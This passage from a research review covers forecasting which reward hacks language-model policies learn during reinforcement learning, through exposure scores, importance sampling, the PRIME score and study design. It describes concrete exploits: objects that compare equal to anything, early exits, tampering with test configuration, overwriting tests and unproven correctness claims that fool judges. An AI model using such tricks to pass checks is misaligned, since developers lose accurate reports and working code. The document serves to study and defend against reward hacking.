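To forecast which loophole a policy will use, a team can combine the search results with the policy's own habits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this with language models that judge answers to mathematics problems. For each of 14 known exploits, they calculated

exposure = N · p · a

where N is the number of responses per training step, p is how often the starting policy writes the exploit, and a is how often the judge accepts it. Exposure is therefore the expected number of times per step that training rewards the exploit. Suppose a policy writes a lone bracket in 1% of responses and claims without proof that its answer is correct in 4%. If the judge accepts 90% of the brackets and 60% of the claims, their exposures with 256 responses per step are 2.3 and 6.1. A probe of the judge alone would put the bracket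 first, but exposure predicts that the policy will learn to make unproven claims.

The 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost never wrote these exploits by itself, so Lyu and colleagues added them to its supervised training data at different rates before reinforcement learning. Hacking took off in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the exploit that took off first had the highest exposure. It had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs and the highest starting frequency in only two.

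They then recorded predictions for ten more runs before training began. In six runs, they added only two exploits, chosen so that exposure gave a different prediction from either the acceptance rate or the starting frequency. Exposure was right in all six. In the other four runs, they blocked one exploit with a rule, and in three of those, exposure correctly predicted which exploit would take off first.

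This is the best evidence so far that a team can predict which known exploit a policy will learn first. Probing the judge alone was still useful. The acceptance rate separated exploits that took off from those that didn't with an AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.974 for exposure. The acceptance rate can also be a better guide to what happens later. In four of the two-exploit runs, the exploit the judge accepted less often took off first, but by step 300 the other exploit had replaced it in three of them. In those three runs, a team that looked only at the final policy would have concluded that the acceptance rate had predicted the hack.

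The experiment by Lyu and colleagues also helps explain why the policy in Huang and colleagues' study hacked a fine-tuned verifier but not its parent, although both did badly on the probe. Lyu and colleagues tested exact strings rather than averaging over many similar ones. The fine-tuned verifier accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems and the parent on 13%, a much larger gap than Huang and colleagues found for empty symbols in general. When trained on hard problems, policies hacked the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the parent in one of three, so the parent was also hackable, though less easily.

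Hacking never became common on easy problems. An accepted exploit gets a larger advantage when most of the other responses in its GRPO group fail, and Lyu and colleagues calculate that this advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

There are two main reasons for caution. The researchers artificially raised the exploits' frequencies, and in the main runs the added exploits made up about a quarter of the supervised examples. They also tracked only exploits they already knew about, so the method depends on a search or a list of past hacks to supply candidates.

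The same calculation should work for a code verifier if the team counts how often the starting policy uses each loophole with the planned training prompt. But the exposure needed for a hack to take off probably differs between setups. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, no exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took off. Qwen3-4B overwrote its tests so rarely at the start that the hack's exposure was at most 0.23, yet it learned the hack within 100 steps.

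## Can measurements taken early in training forecast later hacks?

A probe of a frozen verifier gives the same result at every training step, even though the policy's chance of using a loophole changes during training. The exposure formula accounts for the policy, but it requires counting how often the policy writes each exploit, and many exploits are too rare to count at first. Researchers have tried to estimate these small probabilities, or find other early signs of hacking, by measuring the policy and the reward together. The results are promising, but most come from settings where the hacks were already known.

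### Estimating a rate too low to count

Suppose a policy hacks a problem once in a million responses. A team that samples 10,000 responses will almost certainly see no hacks, and it would also see none if the true rate were one in a trillion. Importance sampling makes the hack more common by starting the response for the policy, then corrects for that help:

1. Draw an opening y from another source, such as a model that already cheats.
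2. Let the policy continue from that opening. Record E = 1 if the result is an exploit and E = 0 if it isn't.
3. Multiply E by p(y)/q(y), where p(y) is the probability that the policy would have written the opening itself, and q(y) is the probability that the source would.
4. Average the results over many openings.

As a formula,

probability of an exploit = average over y drawn from q of E · p(y)/q(y)

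Suppose the source writes "The checker only reads the exit code" 10% of the time, while the policy writes it once in 100,000 responses and hacks 40% of the time after it. Each hack sampled with this opening has a weight of 0.0001 (0.00001 / 0.1), so the opening adds 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.0001 to the average, or four in a million. That is the policy's correct rate of hacks that begin this way, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate it.

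The method underestimates the hack rate when most of the policy's hacks follow openings that the source rarely writes. Suppose one in 1,000 of the policy's ordinary-looking responses also ends in an exploit. The true rate is then about 0.1%, which is 250 times the estimate of four in a million.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate the probability of outputs that small models produce between one time in a billion and one time in 100,000. Importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the models' internal activations, and both methods beat plain sampling. But Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling is at least as hard as an adversarial search, because it has to find examples of the behaviour.

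### Openings from a model that already cheats

EleutherAI tried importance sampling on djinn, its set of coding problems with deliberately flawed verifiers. It trained GPT-OSS 20B on some types of exploits and saved checkpoints during training. It then used the early checkpoints to forecast which other types of exploits the model would later use.

The openings came from a "donor", another copy of GPT-OSS. EleutherAI trained the donor on problems followed by exploits, with no reasoning in between, then let it reason before answering. The donor still hacked in about 34% of cases, and its reasoning generally included an explicit intention to hack. EleutherAI calls this method "reasoning interpolation". The donor's reasoning should still resemble the original model's, because the training examples contained no reasoning.

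For comparison, EleutherAI also took openings from a donor based on Qwen 3 8B and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write some. The related donor's openings were the most natural, with an average log-probability of −15.8 for the first five words, compared with −28.8 for Claude's and −44.5 for the Qwen donor's. At 100 words, they also led to exploits most often, 18.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% for Claude's and 3.8% for the Qwen donor's.

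Even so, the estimated hacking rates were poor. This table compares them with the rates that EleutherAI measured by sampling without any prepared opening.

| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% | About 97,000 times too low |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% | 60 times too low |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% | 90,000 times too low |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% | 35 times too low |
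| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% | 5.5 times too low |
| 76 | 140% | 35% | 4 times too high |
| 228 | 110% | 61% | 1.8 times too high |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. They were also very noisy because each typically depended on one to ten successful exploits. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose by half. Later estimates exceeded 100%, which is impossible for a probability. A team therefore couldn't conclude from a low estimate that a run is safe.

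### A perfect score on an easy test

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. For each exploit type, EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first two or three checkpoints and used its slope to forecast whether the model would eventually hack more than 10% of the time.

| Basis of the forecast | AUC, two checkpoints | AUC, three checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Openings from the related donor | 0.90 | 1.00 |
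| Openings from the Qwen donor | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Openings written by Claude | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Log-probability of example exploits, with no opening | 0.50 | 0.45 |

These scores come from only 16 cases. In the model trained on exploits, six types passed the 10% threshold and two didn't. The other eight cases came from control training on unrelated data, which never led to frequent hacking. The AUC compares each of the six positives with each of the ten negatives. In 48 of those 60 pairs, the negative is a control.

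That makes the test very easy. A forecast that separates the model trained on exploits from the control, but gives all eight of its exploit types the same score, would have an AUC of 0.90. It would get the 48 control pairs right and half credit for the other 12. Reasoning interpolation scored exactly 0.90 with two checkpoints. Its perfect score with three is better evidence, because it also requires ranking the two types that stayed rare below the six that didn't. A random ordering of those eight would do that one time in 28.

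The test shows why measuring the policy matters. A probe of the verifiers alone must give each exploit type the same score whichever model is being trained. If the eight control cases cover the same eight types, no ranking of the verifiers could have an AUC above 0.70.

The last row of the table shows that the trend in an exploit's log-probability had no predictive value here, which is a reason for caution about judging exploits by that measure. However, EleutherAI placed each example exploit directly after the prompt, although GPT-OSS normally reasons before it writes code. Log-probability might be more informative for a model that answers directly.

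The biggest limitation is that EleutherAI used supervised training instead of reinforcement learning, partly because it gave a much more predictable learning curve, which is also easier to forecast. Supervised training raises the probability of an exploit whether or not the model ever samples it, while reinforcement learning can reward an exploit only after the policy samples it. Two exploits with the same early slope could therefore have different outcomes in reinforcement learning if the policy happens to sample one more often.

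The donor also learned from the same exploit types that EleutherAI wanted to forecast. A team could get examples of these from a loophole search, but the method would give no direct warning about exploits that the search missed.

### Hacks that begin by accident

The early estimates were too low mainly because the donor's openings stated a plan to cheat, and most early exploits didn't start that way. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the 56 exploits had no exploit-related word in the reasoning. When such a word did appear, it typically came about three-quarters of the way through, compared with 41% of the way through by checkpoint 44. The related donor often mentioned the exploit within its first four words.

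Researchers who look only for deliberate cheating can therefore miss how hacks begin. Still, EleutherAI concludes that deliberate hacking was a useful early sign here even though it wasn't yet the main way the model hacked.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the openings in importance sampling can come from a mixture of sources. A team could therefore fix part of the problem simply by taking half from the donor and half from the policy itself. The weight p/q could then never exceed 2, and the estimate would include accidental exploits about as reliably as plain sampling with half the samples. This would have corrected most of the error at checkpoint 15, where plain sampling had already found 56 exploits, but it wouldn't help with accidental exploits that are too rare for plain sampling to find.

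*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples from the original model instead of a separate source, and shifts the sampling budget towards partial responses that look likely to lead to an exploit. This doesn't require the plan to be written out, but something in the partial response still has to indicate that an exploit is coming. Such a sign could be hard to find if the reasoning looks ordinary until the last few lines of code.

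Another approach is to extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicts how often a model will show a behaviour across many new queries, even when the behaviour never appears in the evaluation. But those forecasts are for a model that has finished training, so they don't account for the effects of further training.

### Asking the policy what the tests will accept

A policy may be able to explain an exploit before using it often. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tested whether this ability, which they call PRIME, gives early warning of hacking. All three had also worked on the Hacker attacker.

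The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO on about 3,200 programming problems. The reward came from an incomplete set of tests, which a program could pass dishonestly in three ways: by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, by exiting early, or by tampering with a configuration file that the tests use. A response counted as a hack if it passed at least 80% of these tests but less than 10% of a complete set. The policy saw only the problem statement.

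At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues showed the policy a fixed set of hacks and asked three questions about each one:

- Does this program solve the problem?
- Would a limited set of tests accept it?
- Is there a concrete way in which it could pass while failing the task?

Two language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of hacks for which all three answers got at least a 4.

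Scores on the three questions passed 0.25 in order, at about steps 27, 47 and 103. Sustained hacking, defined as a hack rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164. The combined score passed 0.35 at about step 124, giving about 40 steps of warning. Sustained hacking was about 20 steps away when the combined score was 0.55 and more than 60 steps away when it was 0.15.

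A rising hack rate is already a warning, so the PRIME score is useful only if it tells the team something the hack rate doesn't. Beigi and colleagues took 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began and sorted them by current hack rate and PRIME score. The table gives the average hack rate 20 steps later.

| PRIME score now | Hack rate now under 5% | Hack rate now 5–15% | Hack rate now 15–30% |
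|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

A policy that hardly hacked but had a high score later hacked more (37%) than one that already hacked 15–30% of the time but had a low score (25%). This is the best evidence that the score adds information about both when policies hack and how severely.

However, the score might forecast hacking partly because it tracks how far training has progressed. Both the score and the hack rate rise during training, so among checkpoints with little hacking, those with high scores probably came later in their runs. If most runs start hacking at around step 164, the step number alone would forecast hacking well. Beigi and colleagues don't report how accurate that forecast is, though it would be the natural baseline.

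The 40-step lead also depends on the two thresholds. The paper that reports it calls the 0.35 threshold descriptive, but says that nearby values give the same order. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) dates onset less arbitrarily, by trying 12 pairs of thresholds and taking the step that comes up most often. It also finds that biases towards particular tones or wording tend to appear early in training, while self-praise appears later. A lead measured on three coding exploits may therefore not apply to other hacks.

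### What the PRIME score measures

Scores on the first question seem to reflect how clearly the policy answers more than whether its answer is right. Graders are told to give a 4 for a clear assessment of whether the program solves the task, and they don't see any test results. At step 40, after scores on this question had passed their threshold, the policy's reasoning still treated 82% of the hacks as correct solutions. By step 200, it treated only 14% as correct and acknowledged that 74% were wrong.

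This pattern fits EleutherAI's finding that early exploits look accidental. In an example from step 40, the policy returns an object that equals everything and describes this as ensuring that the output matches. By step 140, it writes that the trick doesn't solve the problem but that the tests will accept it. The two studies may seem to disagree about whether exploit reasoning comes before hacking because they cover different stages. EleutherAI examined exploits when they made up less than 1% of attempts, while Beigi and colleagues dated the start of hacking to when it reached 25%.

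Beigi and colleagues tested whether the abilities behind the score contribute to hacking by removing them from the model's internal activations. For each of the three questions, they computed a direction in activation space by subtracting the average activation on low-scoring examples from the average on high-scoring ones. Removing all three directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did. Coding accuracy without the flawed tests barely changed (61% to 59%), whereas removing a direction for coding success cut it to 44%.

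This is decent evidence that the score does more than track how long training has run. But removing the directions also reduced the number of partly correct solutions that passed the flawed tests, and it increased ordinary failures. Some of the 26 points may come from making the policy worse at passing tests in general, whether or not it hacks. The directions came from step 200, after hacking had begun, so a team couldn't have used them to monitor a first run.

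The PRIME score can't forecast hacking by itself, because whether a policy hacks also depends on the reward. At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues copied the policy and continued training one copy on the complete tests. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its score stayed at about 0.73, so anyone relying on the score alone would have expected heavy hacking. When they brought back the flawed tests 80 steps later, sustained hacking returned in only 22 steps, so the score had correctly indicated that the policy could still hack.

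Comparisons between models are also unreliable. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest final score (0.82) in one comparison, yet it hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models of similar size. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training partly suppressed hacking. A threshold set on one model could therefore give false alarms on another.

### Learning the pattern from smaller runs

SimHack takes the early measurements on smaller models, so the forecast is ready before the main run starts. For each training problem, the simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other outcome. At each step, it draws simulated responses and updates these probabilities. A rewarded hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. Deng and colleagues estimate the strength of these effects from the smaller runs, then enter the larger model's starting frequencies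 and repeat the simulation 100 times to get a range of onset times.

The average error of 11.3% slightly overstates the simulator's accuracy. For one of the eight recipes, which had a lower learning rate, both the simulator and the comparison based on real runs had an error of exactly zero, probably because hacking never took over in those runs. In that case, the scoring rule sets the onset to the final step. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%, still much lower than the 26.9% for the comparison based on real runs.

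The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while a single run of the larger model took about 49. The method therefore saves compute only when a team wants to compare at least three recipes. Deng and colleagues used it to choose the order of training problems. In real training, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average with the four orders they selected than with four ordinary ones. Probing the verifier could not have produced this result, because the verifier was the same in every run.

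### Predicting the trained policy from other policies

A team with a new reward model might want to see the policy that training would produce, not just a hacking rate. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) approximates that policy by combining policies already trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting policy, but with other rewards.

According to the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, a trained policy's probabilities, divided by the starting ones, reveal the reward up to a constant for each prompt. If the new reward is a weighted sum of two old ones, α₁r₁ + α₂r₂, then

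π_new ∝ π₀ · (π₁/π₀)^α₁ · (π₂/π₀)^α₂

Suppose both weights are 0.5, and a response has probability 1% under the starting policy, 4% under the first trained policy and 9% under the second. The formula gives 1% × √4 × √9 = 6%, before rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one.

A real reward model is rarely an exact sum of others, so Hamidieh and colleagues estimate the weights. They score a sample of responses with the new reward and use regression to find the combination of existing policies that best matches the scores. They also calculate "coverage", the share of the variation in scores that this combination explains on prompts left out of the fit. Low coverage is a reason not to trust the prediction.

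The method works well when the new reward resembles the old ones. One test used policies trained on five smaller reward models to predict the result of training on an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. The prediction matched the real policy's gain in reward and was closer to that policy than a second training run was. In a broader test, each of 50 trained policies was predicted from others. A prediction failed if it recovered less than half of the reward gain and was no closer to the trained policy than the starting policy was. Of the 23 predictions with better coverage, 3 failed, compared with 15 of the other 27. Most of these policies had only 0.6 billion parameters.

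But Hamidieh and colleagues never tested whether PoEM predicts hacks, and they state that they haven't tested it on unintended effects. Matching the gain in reward doesn't show that PoEM can predict hacks, because a hacked policy also gets a high reward. When choosing policies trained on ten public reward models for one experiment, they also removed some likely hacks by dropping any policy for which at least half of the responses shared one surface feature, such as emoji.

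They also explain how coverage could miss a hack. If the new reward model scores an exploit one point higher than the combination predicts, the exploit could rise from one in 10,000 responses to 69% of them, as in the earlier example with β = 0.1. One of their fits used 1,292 responses, and a sample of that size has only a 12% chance of containing the exploit. If the exploit is missing from the sample, the forecast can be badly wrong even when coverage is perfect.

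PoEM is more likely to predict hacks that several reward models share. If the existing policies learned to pad their answers and the new reward model also overrates length, the combined policy should write longer answers. Nobody would have to list padding as a possible hack beforehand, which is an advantage over reasoning interpolation and the PRIME score. The policies that Hamidieh and colleagues dropped for their surface features would make a good first test, since we already know what PoEM should predict for them.

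## How should a study of predictive validity be designed and scored?

A convincing study would record a probe's forecast before training, train policies on the unchanged reward, and compare the forecast with the hacks the policies learn, using a scoring rule fixed in advance. Lyu and colleagues have come closest, but they tracked only 14 known patterns and planted them in the policy's training data. A study of an ordinary reward model would also have to handle hacks that nobody had listed beforehand.

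### From a frozen list to a second round of training

The design has five steps:

1. Run the probe and publish a dated list of the exploit types it flags, with a description and examples of each.
2. Train several policies on the unpatched reward, with several random seeds each, plus control policies on the best available measure of true reward.
3. Ask raters who haven't seen the list to read the policies' responses and describe any hacks.
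4. Match the raters' descriptions to the list, using a rule published with it.
5. Patch only the listed exploits and train new policies from the same starting point.

The list of predicted weaknesses needs a cut-off, because a tester who lists every conceivable weakness can't be wrong about which one the policy will learn. Lyu and colleagues made their ten advance predictions easy to refute by naming the first pattern and giving a range of steps in which hacking would start. For the six runs with two planted patterns, they trained only if the competing forecasts clearly disagreed. They dropped one planned pair because the disagreement held in only 55–66% of resampled datasets. This is a good use of compute, since you can't tell which method is better from a run where every forecast is the same.

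Several seeds are necessary because a hack may appear in only some runs. If it appears in 30% of them, the chance of seeing it at least once is 66% with three seeds and 97% with ten. A few runs can also give similar results by chance. This happened with the first three seeds on two tasks in *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, so the confidence intervals were wider with 20 seeds than with three.

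Comparing hack rates before and after a patch takes more runs. The usual formula for the number of seeds in each group is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² · σ²/Δ²

where Δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation between seeds. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If σ and Δ are both five percentage points, n is 16, which is also the number that *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives for a five-point gain. Halving Δ quadruples n. The same source warns that σ must come from independent runs, not from the variation between checkpoints of a single run.

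The raters should see responses from the trained, control and starting policies in random order. A behaviour counts as learned only if training made it more common. Lyu and colleagues required a pattern's share of wrong but accepted answers to be at least five percentage points above its starting value in two consecutive evaluations. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, handled borderline cases sensibly. Language models read every trial, the researchers checked each counted exploit by hand, and they published eleven borderline cases without counting them.

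The matching rule should require evidence that the exploit earned the reward. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), a program counts as a confirmed hack only if a detector finds a known trick in the code, the flawed tests accept the program, and stricter tests reject it. The detector alone would also flag tricks that never ran. For a reward model, the equivalent check is to remove the suspected feature and see whether the score falls, as Tiwari and colleagues did by rephrasing their policy's solutions. The person doing the matching should see all the exploit types under study but not know which ones the probe flagged.

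After the patch, the study has to measure all hacking and true reward, not just whether the listed exploits still work, because a patch can block those exploits and leave others open. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports that patches to agent benchmarks stopped almost all the original exploits, but only four patches cut the hack rate by more than half when the researchers attacked again. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), an adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases after the first repair.

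Four runs by Lyu and colleagues illustrate the patch step. In two of them, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, which a probe of the judge would have ranked first. The same pattern took off as before, so the patch had targeted the wrong exploit. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that had taken off in the original run. Another took off only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had, so even patching the right exploit delayed hacking only briefly.

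### Precision, recall and luck

Recall is the share of learned hack types that were on the probe's list, and precision is the share of listed types that a policy learned. Suppose the catalogue has 20 types, including those the probe tested and any others the raters found. The probe lists 12 of them, and the policies learn five, three of which are on the list. Recall is then 3/5, or 60%, and precision is 3/12, or 25%.

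A recall of 60% sounds respectable, but the list covers 60% of the catalogue. A random list of 12 types would contain 12 × 5/20 = 3 of the learned hacks on average, so the probe showed no skill. The chance that a random list contains exactly k of the five is

C(12, k) · C(8, 5 − k) / C(20, 5)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

| Learned types on the list | Recall | Precision | Chance that a random list does at least as well |
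|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 25% | 70% |
| 4 | 80% | 33% | 31% |
| 5 | 100% | 42% | 5% |

Even perfect recall would be weak evidence here, because the list is so long that a random one of the same length would match it about 5% of the time (792/15,504). If the probe had flagged only five types and four of them were learned, a random list would do as well only 0.5% of the time.

The other remedy is to test more reward models. If the probe flagged 12 of 20 types on each of ten reward models, and each model's policies learned five, an average overlap of at least four would occur by chance about one time in 1,000. Running extra seeds on one reward model shows more reliably what policies learn from it, but still tests only one list of flagged types.

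The patch step needs a similar correction. Patching 12 types at random would on average fix three of the five learned hacks, so some improvement after patching doesn't show that the forecast was good. The team should also patch 12 randomly chosen types in a second copy of the reward model and check whether patching the probe's list works better.

### A cheap forecast to beat

A random list is still too weak a comparison, because policies are more likely to learn some exploits than others. The probe should also beat a forecast based on baseline frequency, which predicted amplification fairly well within a single setup. To make this forecast, the team samples responses from the starting policy, counts each exploit type, and lists the 12 most common. If that list contains four of the five learned hacks and the probe found only three, the probe predicted them less well than the frequency forecast.

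Counting how often each type of hack appears in the starting policy's responses takes little compute. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 responses for each starting policy and set of problems, about 5% of the number in one training run. If a type never appears in a sample that size, its frequency is below 0.075% with 95% confidence. A second baseline, a standard list of hacks known from earlier projects, takes no compute and guards against crediting a probe for predicting hacks that were already known.

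The fairest comparison uses only the cases where the forecasts differ. When Lyu and colleagues compared the probe's measure, exposure, with the judge's acceptance rate, exposure alone was right in six cases and the acceptance rate alone in none. The two-sided probability of a split this lopsided by luck is 2 × 0.5⁶, or 3.1%. But their 12 main runs with hacking came from only three starting policies and weren't fully independent, so they also counted by starting policy, adding six from later runs. Exposure was right for all nine starting policies and the acceptance rate for two, a difference that would happen by luck 1.6% of the time.

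A probe that predicts hacks less accurately than baseline frequency could still be worth running if combining the two predicts them more accurately than frequency alone. The team should also specify the combined forecast in advance.

### EPIC: a forecast tested against trained policies

An older precedent comes from simulated control tasks. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced EPIC, a distance between two reward functions that can be computed without training a policy. They then trained policies on several rewards to see whether the distance predicted the results.

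In these tasks, a reward function R scores each move, in which an action a takes the agent from state s to state s′. Two reward functions can give different scores and still favour the same policy, for example if one adds a bonus for approaching the goal and takes it back when the agent retreats. EPIC first removes such differences by replacing R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

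where S, A and S′ are random states and actions, and γ is the discount on future rewards. The distance is then

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a test set of moves. D is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for the wrong reward loses at most

16K · ‖R‖ · D/(1 − γ)

in true reward, where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K must be large enough that no move is more than K times as common under the optimal policies as in the test set. If a policy makes a move that the test set lacks, no K is large enough and the guarantee disappears. Probes of language models face the same problem when a policy writes responses that the tester never tried.

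In the main test, an agent had to get around a wall to reach a goal. The distances below are from the true reward and are multiplied by 1,000. The returns are measured with the true reward and averaged over nine seeds.

| Reward used for training | Distance, random moves | Distance, random and expert moves | Return after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.04 | −5.19 |
| Learned from reward labels | 35.8 | 26.1 | −5.47 |
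| Learned from preferences | 68.7 | 56.8 | −5.57 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 572 | 404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 776 | 894 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 17.0 | 397 | −30.4 |

EPIC ranked the four learned rewards correctly, but two simpler distances did too when tested on random moves. The correct ranking is therefore no reason to prefer EPIC, whose advantage was that its results changed less with the choice of test moves. Without the simpler distances for comparison, readers might have mistaken the correct ranking for an advantage of EPIC.

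The researchers designed the Mirage reward to score misleadingly well on these methods. It matches the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it gives more reward than at the goal. Random moves rarely reach that spot, so Mirage looked better than any learned reward, yet policies trained on it did about as badly as the worst. Adding an expert's moves exposed the flaw, because they took the agent past the wall, where random moves could then reach the spot. A team testing an unfamiliar reward, unlike these researchers, wouldn't know where the flaws were, so it couldn't tell whether its test set had reached them all.

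The study must train new policies because a reward can work for the policy trained alongside it and fail for a new one. This happened with two rewards learned from demonstrations. The policies trained alongside them got returns of −5.43 and −5.05, about as good as training on the true reward, but new policies trained on the finished rewards got −27.3 and −30.7. A patched reward model could likewise look safe on the responses used to repair it and fail when a new policy is trained on it.

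*STARC* (2023) points out that EPIC's guarantee doesn't limit the loss as a share of the reward available, which matters more in practice. It also proves that a large EPIC distance doesn't guarantee a large worst-case loss. EPIC forecasts how much true reward training will lose, so a study could follow its example to rank reward functions, but not to identify specific hacks.

### Choices that change the score

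The score depends heavily on how broadly the study defines an exploit type. Suppose the team sorts the 20 types into four families of five, such as style, flattery, empty answers and tampering. A random list of 12 types includes at least one from every family 98.6% of the time, so almost any list of that length would have perfect recall by family. Broad families also hide differences between the exploits in them. Lyu and colleagues found that a judge's acceptance rate for one string could differ from the average for that string's family by up to 67 percentage points. A practical rule is to treat two exploits as the same type if a single patch removes both.

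If someone pads the catalogue with 80 far-fetched types that the probe didn't flag and no policy learned, recall and precision stay the same. But a random list of 12 types would then contain three or more of the learned hacks only 1.2% of the time, so a probe with no skill would appear to have some. The team should therefore fix the rules for what enters the catalogue before running the probe.

Counting all hacks equally can also mislead. Suppose four of the five learned hacks each lower true reward by one point and the fifth lowers it by 16. A probe that finds three of the minor ones has a recall of 60%, but those three account for only 15% of the harm. Weighting by harm is closer to what a developer cares about, but the score then depends mostly on one hack, which a random list of 12 would include 60% of the time. It seems best to report both figures and choose the formula for harm in advance.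 Hacks also differ in how much they help the policy. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), reading a planted solution file reliably raised models' win rates, while planted logical bugs had weaker or inconsistent effects.

One hack can replace another later in training, as in three of the two-pattern runs by Lyu and colleagues. Raters therefore need responses from several checkpoints, chosen in advance.

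A short training run can also make a patch look better than it is. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new policies on repaired rewards and got near-optimal results in three simulated tasks. In one of them, glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when training lasted much longer than it had during the repair. When *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) extended training from 10 to 100 iterations, new loopholes kept accumulating, even though most environments had reached their highest scores early.

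A good probe can score badly if the policy is too weak to exploit the weaknesses the probe finds. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) found no reward hacking in some short runs, but warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, control runs without planted patterns produced no hacking in 300 steps, while the policy hacked the same judge in all three matching runs with planted patterns. A probe that flagged those patterns would have had a precision of zero in the control runs. The study should therefore include a policy as strong as the one the developer plans to train, and score the probe separately for each policy.

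### What to report with a hack rate

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on evaluating language models and their safety, list five things that a report of reward hacking should state:

- the unit of analysis
- whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code
- the number of independent runs
- the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit
- whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is closed

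The survey doesn't test these rules, but results from other studies support them. A hack rate of 50% could mean that every run hacks half the time or that half the runs hack all the time, and only the unit of analysis distinguishes the two. Results also depend on what the model can see. In Rajan's audit, Claude Sonnet 5.5 could hack 57.8% of tasks when it saw part of the developers' fix, but 32.0% when it didn't. A policy in training wouldn't see that part of the fix either.

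The direction of a measured effect can depend on how many runs a study includes. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same training objective gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each statistically significant by itself. The rule for counting hacks can matter as much. Rajan reports a rate of 16.3% when counting only patches that a reader labelled as hacks, and 8.2% when counting only failures on inputs that the task described.

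Ulurmak and Kurban also advise against pooling different hacking mechanisms into one rate. They note that open-ended red teaming can't estimate how common a failure is without a model of how the cases were sampled, so a probe's list of 12 exploit types doesn't show how often a policy will hack. A study of forecasts should also report the date on which the team froze the list and the score of the baseline-frequency forecast on the same hacks.
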